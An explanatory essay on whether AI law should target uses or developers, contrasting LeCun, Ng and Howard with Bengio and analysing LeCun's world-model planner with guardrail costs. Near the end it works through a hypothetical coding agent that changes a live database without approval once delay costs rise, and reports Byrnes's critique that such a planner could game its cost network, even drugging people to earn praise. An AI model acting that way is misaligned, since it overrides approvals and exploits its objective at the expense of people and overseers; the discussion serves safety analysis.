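# Regulating AI applications or AI development: LeCun's principle, the view of models as tools, and Bengio's reply

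## From research to use: where the law can intervene

Laws on artificial intelligence (AI) can bind the organisations that train AI models, the companies that turn those models into products, or the people who use the products. Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio, whose research helped make current AI possible, disagree about where the law should start. They shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's closest equivalent to a Nobel Prize, with Geoffrey Hinton for their work on deep neural networks (ACM SIGAI, *AI Researchers Win Turing Award*). LeCun was chief AI scientist at Meta's research laboratory and is now executive chairman of a new company, Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI) Labs, and a professor at New York University (American Academy of Arts and Sciences, *Yann LeCun*). Bengio is a professor at the University of Montreal. He is also co-president and scientific director of LawZero, a nonprofit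 that aims to build trustworthy AI (CBS News, *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*).

LeCun holds that the law should govern what people do with AI and leave research and the release of models alone. Bengio holds that a general-purpose model, which can do many kinds of tasks and has no single intended purpose, is hazardous because of what it can do, so the law must place duties on its developer before anyone deploys it.

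### Models, systems and applications

A model is a trained neural network. It consists of a very long list of numbers, called weights, and a short program that does arithmetic with them. Each weight sets the strength of one connection in the network, and training fixes its value. Jeremy Howard, a machine-learning researcher at the laboratory Answer.AI, prints the first ten weights of Meta's Llama 3 70B in *What policy makers need to know about AI* (2024). The first four are 0.0005, 0.0005, 0.0004 and 0.0012. The program that runs the model is under 300 lines long and mostly multiplies lists of numbers together and adds up the results. It takes in text as numbers and outputs numbers that stand for the next word.

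A model cannot receive questions or send answers until someone connects it to inputs, outputs and other software. The result is a system. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat window, web access and filters for harmful content. Engineers can also add software that lets a model plan, remember and operate other programs, which turns the system into an agent that pursues a goal over many steps without asking for approval of each one. An application is a system used for a particular purpose, such as screening job applicants.

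These definitions are tidier than the ones in use. In *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) searched laws, technical standards and academic papers and found 83 definitions of "AI system" and closely related terms and 43 of "AI model", many of them in conflict. Much of the confusion comes from the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries whose wording many legislators have borrowed. In 2022 the OECD wrote that a model "interacts with" its environment, which Sun and colleagues think is a mistake. A game-playing model, for instance, produces a probability for each possible move, and the surrounding software makes the move. They propose that a model consists of the trained weights and the network's architecture, and that a system adds other components, including an interface for inputs and outputs.

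Where a court or regulator draws this line can decide who is at fault. In China, a court convicted the developers of AlienChat, a chatbot application, of producing obscene material. It did not blame the developer of the underlying model, because it found that the components added to the model had drawn out the obscene output. Italy's data protection authority faced a harder case in 2023, when it banned ChatGPT over the personal data that OpenAI had used to train GPT-3.5. It let the service return once OpenAI had added disclosures. These changed the system, but the data may well have remained in the model, as Sun and colleagues point out.

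### The stages and who acts in them

The first stage is research, in which scientists at universities and companies develop methods and often publish them. Anyone with enough money and skill can then try the published methods.

A developer, the organisation that trains a model, turns the methods into a working network. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which more than 100 experts wrote with Bengio as chair, describes the steps. Staff and data workers gather and clean a huge number of examples, mostly from the internet. Pre-training then runs for weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips and produces a "base model" with broad knowledge. In post-training, the developer refines the base model, for example by rewarding answers that people prefer or computer code that passes a check. Building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

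The balance between these steps affects where a rule should apply. Howard estimated in 2024 that training the base model generally took more than 99% of the computation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that gains in ability since January 2025 have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation at the time of use. A rule based only on the size of the first training run would miss a growing part of what makes a model capable.

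Testing overlaps with training. The developer, sometimes with outside experts, tests the model on standard problems and tries to provoke dangerous or faulty behaviour. Testing an agent requires giving it software to act through, so the developer is already testing a system rather than a model alone.

The developer may then run the model inside its own company, for instance to help its engineers write code. This use, called internal deployment, can begin long before any customer sees the model, or replace a public launch altogether. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* identifies internally deployed systems as a part of the industry that the public and policymakers find especially hard to see into.

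The model may then reach other organisations. A deployer is the organisation that runs a system or offers it to users, and it may also be the developer. For example, a software company might rent access to a model, build a customer-service chatbot on it and sell the chatbot to a bank. The developer, the software company, the bank and the customer who types the question would then each have some influence over what happens.

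The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) used "developer" for any organisation that designs, builds, integrates, adapts or combines models or systems, which would include the software company too. LeCun and Bengio are arguing about developers in the narrower sense of organisations that train the models.

### Release and deployment

Howard wrote his essay about SB 1047, a California bill on large models that repeatedly used the words "release" and "deploy" without defining either. He proposed that release should mean making a model's weights and code available to others, free or for money. Deployment should mean creating and running a system that uses the weights and code, either as part of an application or through an application programming interface (API), which lets other companies' software send requests to the model and receive answers. His definition of deployment includes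 internal use and training runs in which tests connect the model to outside systems.

Whether a law covers release or deployment makes a large difference to which companies it affects. When Howard wrote, OpenAI and Anthropic offered their main models only through products and APIs, so a rule on release would hardly have affected them. It would have directly affected Meta, which published the weights of Llama. Howard recommended that legislators regulate deployment and not release.

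The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines release and deployment differently from Howard. It uses "model release" for any access to the base model, whether people download the weights or only send requests through an API, and "deployment" for finished systems with tools and interfaces. Selling API access to a model therefore counts as deployment for Howard but as release in the Report. The European Union's AI Act uses a third test, whether a company has placed the model on the EU market. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* concludes that this test leaves the Act's application to purely internal models uncertain.

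Howard's distinction is more useful for the dispute between LeCun and Bengio because it depends on who holds the weights. A company that runs a model behind an API can monitor how customers use it and end their access. Once others have copied the weights, nobody can recall them, and anyone with a copy can run the model unmonitored.

Other programmers can also change a released model. Howard gives the example of Qwen 2 72B, a Chinese model that answered a question about Taiwan by saying that Taiwan had never been a country. Other programmers fine-tuned the model, training it further for about 0.03% of the original training time. Their version called Taiwan a sovereign state whose status is disputed. Anyone writing a rule about what a released model may say or do has to decide whether the original developer is responsible for such modified versions.

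### Whom a rule binds, and when

The phrases "regulating applications" and "regulating development" each combine two choices. A legislator has to decide whether a rule binds the developer, the deployer or the user, and whether it applies before or after harm occurs. A safety requirement applies before harm, for example by keeping a product off the market until it has been tested. Liability and punishment come afterward, when a victim sues or a prosecutor brings charges.

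Rules for uses and rules for developers can each apply before or after harm occurs. A health regulator can require clinical trials before a company sells a diagnostic app, which is a strict rule about a use. A legislature can make developers pay for damage their models cause without requiring a licence, an inspection or anything else beforehand. The choice between regulating uses and regulating developers therefore does not settle how strict the rules should be or whether developers should need a licence. Some duties respond to one incident in order to prevent another, such as the AI Act's requirement that developers of the most capable models report serious incidents.

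A use-based rule imposes duties that depend on what AI is used for. A developer duty applies to a developer because of the model it trains, however the model is later used. One company can be subject to both. A developer that sells its own recruitment software must follow the recruitment rules like any other vendor, but those rules don't apply to a developer that only trained the model used in another company's product.

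### One model in three products

Suppose a developer trains a general-purpose model and three companies build on it. One sells employers a filter that ranks job applicants, another offers medical advice to patients, and a third runs a coding agent that writes and changes software for its clients. The table illustrates the kinds of duties a legislature might impose and does not describe any particular statute.

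| What the rule covers | Whom it binds | Before harm | After harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring filter (use-based) | The vendor and the employer | Test for bias; let a person review rejections | Discrimination claims from applicants |
| Medical adviser (use-based) | The company that offers it | Show in trials that the advice is accurate | Damages for injured patients |
| Coding agent (use-based) | The company that runs it | Limit what the agent can reach; require approval for changes to live systems | Damages for clients whose systems it breaks |
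| The model inside all three (developer duty) | The developer | Test whether the model can help with cyberattacks or weapons; protect the weights from theft | Fines for skipping the tests; liability for harm the model contributes to |

The weights are identical in every row, but the use-based duties differ because the people at risk differ. Engineers have long worked this way with physical machines. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) considers one humanoid robot in two workplaces. In a care home, its makers must limit the force with which it touches frail residents, who may move unpredictably. In a factory, the robot mainly endangers the workers who service it, so the most important safeguard may be a way for them to switch off its autonomy before they begin. McDermid, Jia and Habli call this kind of analysis "downstream" safety. "Upstream" safety concerns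 what a model can do wherever anyone uses it, such as explaining how to make a bomb or evading human control.

They also explain why it is hard to certify a component without knowing its use. One of them advised on a motor for electric vehicles. A car might have a motor on each wheel, a single one on the rear axle, or some other arrangement, and an analyst who does not know which arrangement will be used must work through them all. A general-purpose model has vastly more possible uses than a motor. No developer could test it for all of them, so the last row of the table covers dangers that stay the same from product to product.

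The rows overlap very little. An employer checking its filter for bias has no reason to ask whether the underlying model can break into computer networks, even though that ability would be in the same weights, and a developer that tests the model for hacking learns nothing about whether the filter scores women lower.

Small changes to the example alter who has which legal duties. If the developer builds the coding agent itself and keeps it for its own engineers, there is no client to protect. A use-based rule then applies only if it treats a company's in-house programming as a regulated use, and a developer duty that begins at the point of sale does not apply. If the developer instead publishes the weights, a stranger can use them to build a fourth product that steals from people's bank accounts. Criminal law applies to the stranger, but the police have to find him to enforce it. A safety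 requirement on the developer would have to take effect before publication, because the developer cannot shut the model off afterwards, though a court could still hold it liable.

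## LeCun's case for regulating uses

LeCun would keep the rules on the hiring filter, the medical adviser and the coding agent but drop most of the duties on the developer of the model inside them. He has held this view since at least June 2021, when he was Facebook's chief AI scientist and the European Union had just proposed a law on AI. "I am generally in favour of regulating a particular application rather than a technology," he said in AFP's *Facebook AI guru says regulate its use, not the tech*.

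His example was facial recognition. In countries with no simple way to check identity, the technology could help people open bank accounts or claim social services. He also mentioned a Gates Foundation project that compares pictures of babies' feet so that health workers don't vaccinate the same baby twice. But he wanted "very strict regulations" to stop anyone from using facial recognition to identify people in public spaces. The EU's data protection agencies had called for an outright ban on that use a week earlier, so LeCun's position was close to the strictest proposal at the time. A legislature that follows his principle can ban a use entirely while keeping the software legal.

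LeCun was still sceptical of the EU's draft, although it too sorted AI systems mainly by their use. He feared that restrictive rules would slow researchers down and leave Europe behind. He therefore has two complaints about AI law, that it targets the wrong thing and that there is too much of it, and one can accept either without the other.

### Where research ends and a product begins

In spring 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published a letter calling on laboratories to take a six-month pause in training models more powerful than GPT-4. Bengio signed it, but LeCun rejected it in a public conversation with the machine-learning researcher Andrew Ng. In *Ng and LeCun on the 6-Month Pause (Transcript)*, LeCun compared a delay in research to "a new wave of obscurantism". He was "all for regulating products that get in the hands of people" but saw no point in regulating the research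 and development behind them.

LeCun pointed to drugs, aircraft and cars as products that governments already regulate to protect the public, but those industries don't all follow the same pattern. A drug company has to show in trials that a medicine is safe and works before selling it. Car makers, LeCun recalled, sold cars with poor brakes and no seat belts, and the safety features and the regulatory agency came later. When someone in the audience asked what would justify a pause, his answer resembled the way cars were regulated. He said a company should stop deploying a product if a small trial reveals real harm, but that harm is very hard to identify before it occurs. Someone who took his drug comparison seriously could support a much stricter rule, under which no product could be sold until its maker had shown that it was safe.

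LeCun also counted GPT-4 as a product. He argued that OpenAI had changed from a fairly open research lab into a company that developed products and kept their workings secret. This narrows the exemption he wants for R&D. A company that trains a model to sell access to it could hardly claim to be doing pure research, and the government could regulate what it sells.

Open models are harder to classify as research or products. Meta's leaders debated every week whether to publish the weights of Llama 2, and LeCun argued vehemently for it, according to French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled*. Meta published them, and many startups built on the model. LeCun treats such releases as part of the free exchange of knowledge that the law should leave alone. But a model that anyone can download is also in people's hands, and its maker can't switch it off as it could a chatbot. Legislators can't decide how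 to treat releases from the distinction between research and products alone, so LeCun has to defend the exemption by arguing for the benefits of openness.

### The argument step by step

LeCun has made his case in pieces, mostly in interviews. Put together, and with some help from Ng on the second step, it goes like this:

1. AI harms people when someone puts it to a particular use.
2. A regulator can judge a use against its purpose, for example by checking whether a diagnostic tool finds tumours. A general-purpose model has no single purpose to judge it against.
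3. Existing law already covers many uses, because companies in regulated industries must follow the same rules whether or not they use AI.
4. Rules on research and release slow the spread of knowledge, including the knowledge that would make AI safer.
5. Such rules also burden open developers and small companies most, which leaves control of AI with a few large ones.
6. The law should therefore regulate uses and leave research, publication and the release of weights alone.

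LeCun made the claim about existing law in a December 2023 interview with Wired, which TechRadar's *AI is not the problem but regulation might be a big one* summarises. He pointed out that anyone who uses AI in an industry such as pharmaceuticals has to obey that industry's rules. This is a good example for him because a regulator that demands clinical trials doesn't need to know whether a chemist or a model proposed the molecule. But the example works because a regulator oversees drug companies. Nobody licenses a hobbyist who runs a coding agent at home, and a criminal who uses one to break into a bank has already decided to ignore the law.

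LeCun told the South Korean newspaper 중앙일보 in 2023 that consumer products need regulation but that people should do more AI research, partly to learn how to make AI safer (*AI에 인류멸종? 1초도 믿은 적 없다"…'딥러닝 아버지' 반기*). As an example, he told Ng that language models had let social networks detect hate speech in most of the world's languages, which he said had been impossible four or five years earlier. This is decent evidence that research can produce safeguards, though it comes from an executive of a company that ran several of those networks.

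LeCun's favourite comparison is the printing press. He told Ng that the Catholic Church had resisted it for fear that it would destroy society. He agreed that it did, with a couple of centuries of religious wars in Europe, but said that it also brought the Enlightenment. The Ottoman Empire, he said, stopped the press and became an intellectual backwater. He used the comparison again at the VivaTech fair in Paris in June 2026, where he summed up his position as "Safety yes, blocking the spread of knowledge no", TechCentral.ie reported. The Ottoman history is less certain than he makes it sound. NDTV's *AI Godfather Calls Dario Amodei's Mindset 'Medieval', Questions OpenAI exit* (2026) points out that a press in Aleppo was printing in Arabic by 1706, that the sultan authorised one in the capital in 1727, and that historians doubt some accounts of the earlier bans. The comparison does fit his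 principle, since modern law mostly punishes libel and fraud and lets anyone own a press, but a model may not resemble a book closely enough for the comparison to hold.

Even if steps 1 to 5 are all true, the conclusion doesn't necessarily follow, because a legislature might accept slower research and fewer small companies to prevent a large enough harm. LeCun replies that rules on developers would prevent very little harm, because AI systems do what people design them to do. He has applied this argument even to the OpenAI agents that broke into the company Hugging Face in July 2026, blaming badly designed test environments. His conclusion therefore depends heavily on how well people can control the systems they build.

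LeCun also argues that it is too early to regulate AI models. He told the Financial Times in October 2023 that regulating leading models would be like regulating jet airlines in 1925, before anyone had invented the jet. Debate about extinction should wait, he said, for a design that could learn as well as a cat. This is a weaker claim than his principle, because it would allow rules on developers once such a design exists. The date also weakens his analogy, because the United States passed the Air Commerce Act in 1926 and began to certify the aircraft that people were already flying, decades before jet airliners. Legislators can do the same with AI by writing rules for the models that companies have now.

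### Regulatory capture

Regulatory capture occurs when dominant companies shape the rules to protect their position and keep smaller competitors out. LeCun told the Financial Times that the companies calling for controls on AI "want regulatory capture under the guise of AI safety". He attributed their demands to a "superiority complex", the belief that only they could be trusted to develop AI safely. He said that people had also demanded controls on the early internet, and that it had flourished because it stayed open and decentralised.

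He has since made this accusation mostly against Anthropic. In November 2025 the company announced it had found an AI-powered cyberattack, and Senator Chris Murphy of Connecticut responded with alarm. LeCun wrote to him, "You're being played by people who want regulatory capture" (Fortune, 2025). LeCun thought the announcement was meant to push legislators to restrict open models. At VivaTech in 2026 he accused companies like Anthropic of lobbying to make open source illegal. He also defended open models in a keynote at the United Nations' Open Source Week. Belshaw (2026) transcribed the keynote in *On the importance of Open Source AI*.

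In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on the industry to slow development of the most capable models. LeCun answered four days later in a talk at Sciences Po, a university in Paris. According to Alliancy's *les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine* (2026), he again spoke of a huge superiority complex and said that such warnings partly served to wrap the companies in an ethical cloak. De Agostini's *Yann LeCun contro il CEO di Anthropic Dario Amodei* (2026) reports that he then told Fortune regulatory capture worried him more than human extinction, which didn't worry him at all. On 22 November he wrote on X that Amodei had always hyped the dangers "so that open models would be made illegal" and so that he would stay in control.

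LeCun makes one claim about what Amodei wants and another about what the rules would do. The evidence for the first is thin. Amodei told a Senate hearing in July 2023 that open source was beneficial in most scientific fields and that the open models of the time posed fairly limited risks, though he worried about the release of stronger ones. In July 2026 he stated that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and NDTV notes that he called those without dangerous capabilities a public good. The next month, according to Fortune (2026), he called the choice between regulation that concentrates power and the wide distribution of AI a false one. An executive's denials don't prove much, but LeCun called Amodei "honest" in the same interview in which he called him delusional, as Perfil's *Yann LeCun, un padrino que no tiene miedo* notes. If Amodei is honest about fearing AI, he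 is not scheming to frighten legislators.

LeCun's motives can be questioned too. He argued much of this case while working for Meta, which was giving models away when its rivals were selling access to theirs. He now runs a company that is building a different kind of AI and competes with the laboratories he criticises.

His claim about the effects of regulation is stronger, and it doesn't depend on anybody's motives. A company needs lawyers, testers and paperwork to comply with a rule, and much of that costs the same whether it has fifty employees or fifty thousand. A law that required developers to prevent all serious misuse would also effectively ban capable open models, because strangers can remove the safeguards from a copy once the weights are published.

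That is a good objection to a duty to prevent all misuse, but a much weaker one to a duty to test a model and publish the results, because an open developer can do this as well as a closed one. A legislature can also exempt small developers from either duty. Rules on uses can protect large companies too, since a startup with one medical product finds it harder to pay for clinical trials than an established manufacturer does. LeCun would have to show that duties on developers do more of this damage than the rules he supports. That would take evidence about compliance costs, but his interviews offer comparisons with the internet and the printing press instead.

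### What LeCun told the Senate

LeCun sounded more accommodating in September 2023, when he testified for Meta before the Senate's intelligence committee. In *Testimony of Yann LeCun*, LeCun (2023) argued that open models let outsiders find and fix weaknesses and give businesses tools they could not afford to build. He added that this "doesn't mean that every model can or should be open sourced". He welcomed work with regulators on transparency requirements, safety measures and standards for red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find out how it fails. He asked governments to concentrate on gaps in existing regulation, and so conceded that sector law doesn't cover everything. He also praised the voluntary commitments that Meta and other companies had made to the White House that summer.

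Not all of this fits easily with the strict principle. The statement about open models fits if each company decides what to release, but not if the law decides, and LeCun didn't tell the committee which he meant. The White House commitments included security testing before release and protection for unreleased weights, both of which a developer has to do before anyone has chosen an application. As voluntary promises, they are compatible with his view, since he objects to legal duties and not to careful engineering, but "requirements" that regulators help to set are closer to law.

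The most charitable reading relies on what LeCun had told Ng about GPT-4. If a model sold to the public is a product, the government may set testing standards for it as it does for cars, and LeCun can welcome red teaming without giving up his exemption for research. But then he accepts that the developer of a general-purpose model has a duty before launch, which is much of what Bengio wants. They would still disagree about the release of weights and about models that a company keeps for itself.

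Alternatively, the testimony may reflect Meta's position rather than his own. LeCun told the senators that his work did not involve developing policies, but he wrote "we" when he welcomed the standards. A month later, he told the Financial Times that regulating AI research and development was "incredibly counterproductive" and mentioned none of these qualifications. His later statements also follow the strict version, so the testimony is weak evidence of what he would accept today.

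### Ng's electric motor

Ng makes the fullest argument for the second step, that regulators can judge applications but not models, in *Blenders Versus Bombs* (2024), a letter against California's SB 1047. He defines a technology as a tool that people can apply in many ways to solve various problems, and an application as a specific implementation that meets particular customers' needs. An electric motor is a technology, and it becomes an application when someone puts it in a blender, an electric vehicle, a dialysis machine or a guided bomb.

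Ng then imagines a law that makes the motor's manufacturer liable whenever anyone uses a motor harmfully. Manufacturers would shut down or make motors too tiny to be useful for most purposes. The law might prevent some guided bombs, but it would also deprive us of blenders and dialysis machines. A regulator of applications can work out what makes a blender safe and can ban certain munitions, but no one can tell whether a blender is safe by examining its motor. Ng concludes that safety is a property of applications, not models, a point he credits to Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor.

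He adds that the beneficial uses of AI models, like those of motors, vastly outnumber the harmful ones, and that no one can make sure a model resists every harmful adaptation, just as no one can build a motor that is incapable of harm. Ng knew of no defence against people who fine-tune an open model to remove its safety training. Closed models are vulnerable too, because users keep finding prompts that get round the safeguards, and he cites one such technique that Anthropic's own researchers published. A developer required to guarantee against misuse would therefore be promising something that nobody knows how to do.

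This is a convincing objection to unlimited liability for misuse. But few people propose such liability for motors, and motor makers do have obligations. If a motor's faulty insulation sets a blender on fire, courts in the United States and Europe can hold the motor's manufacturer liable, even though another company designed the blender. So a component can be unsafe in itself, before anyone installs it, and its maker can check for some faults at the factory.

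Motors must also meet rules unrelated to defects. The EU and the United States set minimum energy-efficiency standards for common types of electric motor, which manufacturers must meet before selling them. Regulators could write these standards without knowing whether a given motor would end up in a pump or a fan, because an inefficient motor wastes electricity in both. McDermid and his colleagues found that safety engineers have difficulty certifying a motor for an unknown vehicle. But that difficulty concerns hazards that vary with the vehicle, and Ng needs the stronger claim that there are no other hazards.

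Defect liability supports only part of the case made by Ng's opponents. It would hold developers responsible when a model malfunctions, for example by leaking its customers' private data. But a model that helps a thief write a convincing fraudulent email hasn't malfunctioned, so defect liability would leave that misuse to the criminal law, as Ng and LeCun want. To justify going further, their opponents need examples of useful things that the law restricts because of what people might do with them.

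### Explosives ingredients and pathogens

Several chemicals with ordinary uses can also go into home-made bombs. Hydrogen peroxide bleaches hair and disinfects surfaces, and ammonium nitrate is a fertiliser. A 2019 EU regulation limits the concentrations that shops may sell to the public, including hydrogen peroxide at 12% and nitric acid at 3%. Sellers must report suspicious transactions, and business customers must explain what they want the chemical for.

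Almost all buyers are harmless, so Ng's point about beneficial uses applies to these chemicals as much as to motors. Legislators restricted the sale anyway, because one bomb can kill many people and the police may not find the bomber in time. The concentration limit depends on what the chemical can do, not on what the buyer intends. The rule is still fairly mild, since companies can make the chemicals and sell them to farmers and factories, and chemists can study them. A similar rule for AI would let developers train powerful models but require them to check who gets access. That would conflict with LeCun's exemption for open weights, which anyone can download.

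LeCun told the Senate that AI was as foundational as the microprocessor, but this comparison supports his case less than it seems to. Since 2022 the United States has restricted exports of its most powerful chips to China, based largely on the chips' technical performance rather than how they will be used.

Pathogens are a harder case for LeCun because the rules apply to research. American laboratories must register with the government before they may hold any of the most dangerous microbes, even if they only want to study them. In the 2023 conversation, Ng agreed "almost entirely" that governments should not regulate technology, but he made an exception for a similar case. Researchers in the 1960s and 1970s who combined DNA from different organisms, some of them working with monkey viruses, might have created a new disease that escaped. Ng thought the scientists who met at Asilomar in California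 in 1975 were right to put containment measures in place for some of these experiments.

Ng gave two reasons for treating AI differently. The first was that an AI could escape human control only if it were clever enough to outsmart billions of people, which he thought implausible for decades or longer. The second was that a government can order a company to shut down its servers but cannot shut off a pathogen after its release. The second is a sensible reason to worry less about a model that runs only on its developer's servers. It does not apply to a model whose weights thousands of people have copied, and those are the models that LeCun most wants to protect from regulation. Ng's first reason does not address the risk from these models either, because a person can misuse a copied model without the model outsmarting anyone. Someone who believes that a particular model could help an amateur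 carry out a devastating cyberattack will consider it more like nitric acid than like a motor.

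## The view of models as tools that people control

Motors, printing presses and bottles of nitric acid do nothing until a person uses them. LeCun, Ng and Howard think of AI models in much the same way, which makes it seem natural to regulate the user and leave the maker alone. This tool view combines three claims:

- Neutrality: a model has no purpose of its own, and the person who uses it decides whether it does good or harm.
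- Inertness: a model's weights do nothing until someone runs them.
- Controllability: the people who design an AI system can make it do what they intend and keep it from doing what they forbid.

One can accept some of these claims and reject others. A car with failed brakes is as neutral as any other car and is inert while parked, but nobody can control it on a hill. LeCun relies most on the claim that people can control models, because it is why he expects rules on developers to prevent little harm.

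### Neutrality

The philosopher Joseph Pitt defended the neutrality of technology in a 2014 essay named after a slogan of the American gun lobby, "Guns don't kill, people kill". He held that technological artefacts do not contain values, and that people express their own values in what they choose to build and do.

Pitt was arguing against the political theorist Langdon Winner, whose 1980 essay "Do Artifacts Have Politics?" answered that some do. Winner's best-known example was a set of low bridges over the parkways of Long Island. He wrote that the planner Robert Moses had ordered them low to keep out buses, and with them the poor and Black New Yorkers who depended on buses to reach the beach. Pitt replied that anyone who inspects such a bridge will find stone and a certain clearance but no values. The prejudice, if the story is true, belonged to Moses. (Later scholars have doubted that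 he intended the bridges to have this effect.)

Pitt seems right about where the values are, but that doesn't settle whether to regulate the people who design tools. A low bridge stops buses whatever drivers want, so its designer has made a choice that users can't easily undo. A legislature could set a minimum clearance for bridges without deciding whether bridges have politics. Similarly, the Chinese model Qwen 2 gave its developer's answer on Taiwan to anyone who asked. Pitt could say that the values were the developer's, and a legislator could agree and regulate the developer.

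Howard makes a historical case for neutrality. He points out that people can use pen and paper to help design a cancer drug or a weapon of mass destruction, and that governments have often tried and failed to control technologies this general. In the early 1990s, for example, the US government proposed a chip for communication devices that would give it a back door into encrypted messages. Civil liberties groups fought the plan, and the government gradually relaxed its controls on encryption. Legislators later passed narrower laws, such as rules on children's online privacy and computer hacking.

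Howard's examples are decent evidence that broad controls can be a mistake, but he chose technologies that turned out well, such as writing, computers and open-source software. Asbestos, leaded petrol and nerve gas would give a different impression of what happens when governments wait.

### Inertness

Howard also argues most clearly that models are inert. The numbers that make up a model's weights "just… sit there" on their own, and running the model only produces more numbers. Harm becomes possible when someone connects the outputs to something those outputs can influence. Howard therefore saw nothing to shut down, and he objected to a clause in SB 1047 that required developers to build a means of full shutdown before they started training a model.

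He made one exception, for tests that connect a half-trained model to outside systems, which he counts as deployment. The exception was fairly small in June 2024, when he could describe training as comparing a model's output with the next word of a sentence. It is larger now that developers train agents by having them operate software. Developers also run a model's weights constantly, so the weights are not inert during development.

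A model is inert until someone runs it, but a gun in a drawer is inert too. Any harm comes later, when someone runs the model, which leaves open whether legislators should act before then. Since nobody can recall published weights, a legislator could accept that models are inert and still want a rule that applies before publication.

Howard's rule, which he bases on the view that models are inert, also differs from LeCun's. He proposed keeping SB 1047's threshold, based on the amount of computation used in training, but applying it to systems instead of models. A company that ran a large enough system would then have duties regardless of how it used the system.

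### How LeCun would build in control

LeCun's case that AI can be controlled is partly an engineering proposal. His position paper *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (LeCun, 2022) described a system that predicts the results of its actions before it takes them. Most of the paper is about making machines more capable, but he has since also presented the design as a way to make AI safe. In his 2024 Harvard lecture, *Objective-Driven AI*, he promised systems that could reason and plan "yet are steerable and safe".

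The main part is a world model, which takes the current state of the world and a possible action and predicts the next state. In the 2022 design, the system uses it to plan as follows:

1. A perception module turns data from sensors into a compact description of the current state, s₀.
2. An actor module proposes a sequence of actions, a₀, a₁, a₂ and so on.
3. The world model predicts the state that would follow each action: sₜ₊₁ = Pred(sₜ, aₜ).
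4. A cost module gives each predicted state a number, C(s), which is higher for worse states. The cost of the whole plan is the sum, C(s₁) + C(s₂) + … + C(sₙ).
5. The actor changes the plan to lower the total, and the system repeats the prediction and scoring until it settles on a cheap plan.
6. The system carries out the first action or first few actions, observes what happened, and plans again.

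Engineers have used this method, called model-predictive control, since the 1950s. They traditionally wrote equations that described the machine they wanted to control. LeCun's system would instead learn its world model from data, mostly by observation, because nobody can write equations that describe a kitchen or an office.

The cost of a state is C(s) = IC(s) + TC(s). The designers fix IC, the intrinsic cost, in advance. TC comes from a critic, which learns to estimate intrinsic costs further in the future. Guardrails belong in the intrinsic cost. LeCun suggests that a robot should incur a high cost when it holds a dangerous tool or comes near a fire, and Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022) adds the "violation of hard-coded behavioral constraints". LeCun insists that training must never alter the intrinsic cost, to prevent "an uncontrolled drift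 towards bad behaviors".

Suppose a company asks a coding agent of this kind to repair a slow customer database. The agent's designers have assigned a guardrail cost of 10 to any plan that changes a live system without approval. This number and the others in the example are invented.

| Plan | Cost of delay and remaining faults | Guardrail cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repair a copy and ask for approval | 3 | 0 | 3 |
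| Change the live database at once | 1 | 10 | 11 |
| Do nothing | 8 | 0 | 8 |

The agent repairs a copy because that plan has the lowest total cost. Now suppose the fault is losing the company sales, so the delay raises the cost of repairing a copy to 14, and doing nothing has a cost of 20. The agent changes the live database, because that plan's total of 11 is now the lowest and the guardrail was only one cost among several.

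To prevent this, the designers can make the guardrail a constraint. The planner then discards every plan that it predicts will change the live database without approval, however much time the plan would save, and picks the plan with the lowest cost from the rest. The 2022 paper adds its costs together, as in the table, so a designer who wanted an absolute prohibition would have to add constraints or make some costs very large.

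Either version has an advantage over the way developers make language models safe. A language model produces its answer piece by piece, and developers fine-tune it on examples of good answers. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), LeCun points out that people can ask an infinite number of questions, so the examples always miss a "long tail" of them. A planner would check every plan against its guardrails, including plans for requests that nobody foresaw.

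Researchers have got some of this to work. Language Log's *AMI not AGI?* reproduces the summary of a 2025 paper on V-JEPA 2, a world model of the type LeCun favours. The researchers trained it on over a million hours of internet video and then on less than 62 hours of robot video. It planned how robot arms in two laboratories should pick up and place objects, without any data from the robots there. That is impressive, but picking up objects is very different from running a company's software, and the summary doesn't mention any test of guardrails.

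### What the guardrails would guarantee

If everything worked, the system would never carry out a plan that it predicted would break a constraint. This guarantee covers only the system's predictions, and the designers have to assume quite a lot to extend it to what actually happens in the world.

A guardrail works only if the world model foresees the harm. If a coding agent fails to predict that a routine script will overwrite the live database, the script has a guardrail cost of zero and the agent runs it. LeCun acknowledges in his paper that the natural world isn't completely predictable, especially when it contains other intelligent agents who may be adversaries, and he wants the world model to produce several possible futures. The designers must then decide how much risk is acceptable, because a constraint that forbids any chance of harm would stop a household robot from moving, and a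 looser one permits some accidents.

LeCun's world models are also designed to learn a simplified description of the world that leaves out what is hard to predict, such as the movement of individual leaves near a road. This makes prediction possible, but people are hard to predict too, and a guardrail can't protect someone the description leaves out. LeCun would have another module adjust perception to keep what matters for the task, but for safety, perception would also have to keep what matters to bystanders.

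A further problem is that a system may be unsure what an action will do. LeCun told Manyika that it should then take the action, observe the result and correct its model. He compared this with babies who drop toys to learn about gravity. Dropping a toy is harmless, but a coding agent that is unsure what a command will do to a hospital's network should not run it. The designers would need a guardrail against such experiments, or a sealed-off place for the agent to run them.

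Engineers must also decide what the costs should measure. A limit on the force of a robot's arm is easy to write down because a sensor can measure force, but a rule against deceiving or harming people is much harder. LeCun suggested costs that would reward a robot for perceiving joy in nearby humans and make their pain unpleasant to it. In *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, Byrnes tried to work out how someone would program this. In his version, people score videos for joy, praise and pain. Engineers then train a network to predict the scores and freeze it inside the cost module.

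Byrnes, a researcher on the safety of brain-like AI, argues that the result wouldn't be kind, because the machine could earn excellent scores by strapping people to beds and drugging them until they praised it. A planner also tends to find any mistake in the scoring network, because it compares a vast number of plans and picks the one with the lowest cost. For example, he describes a machine that edits films of happy people until some odd visual texture produces an impossibly high score. The critic can make similar mistakes about the long-term costs of plans unlike any in its experience.

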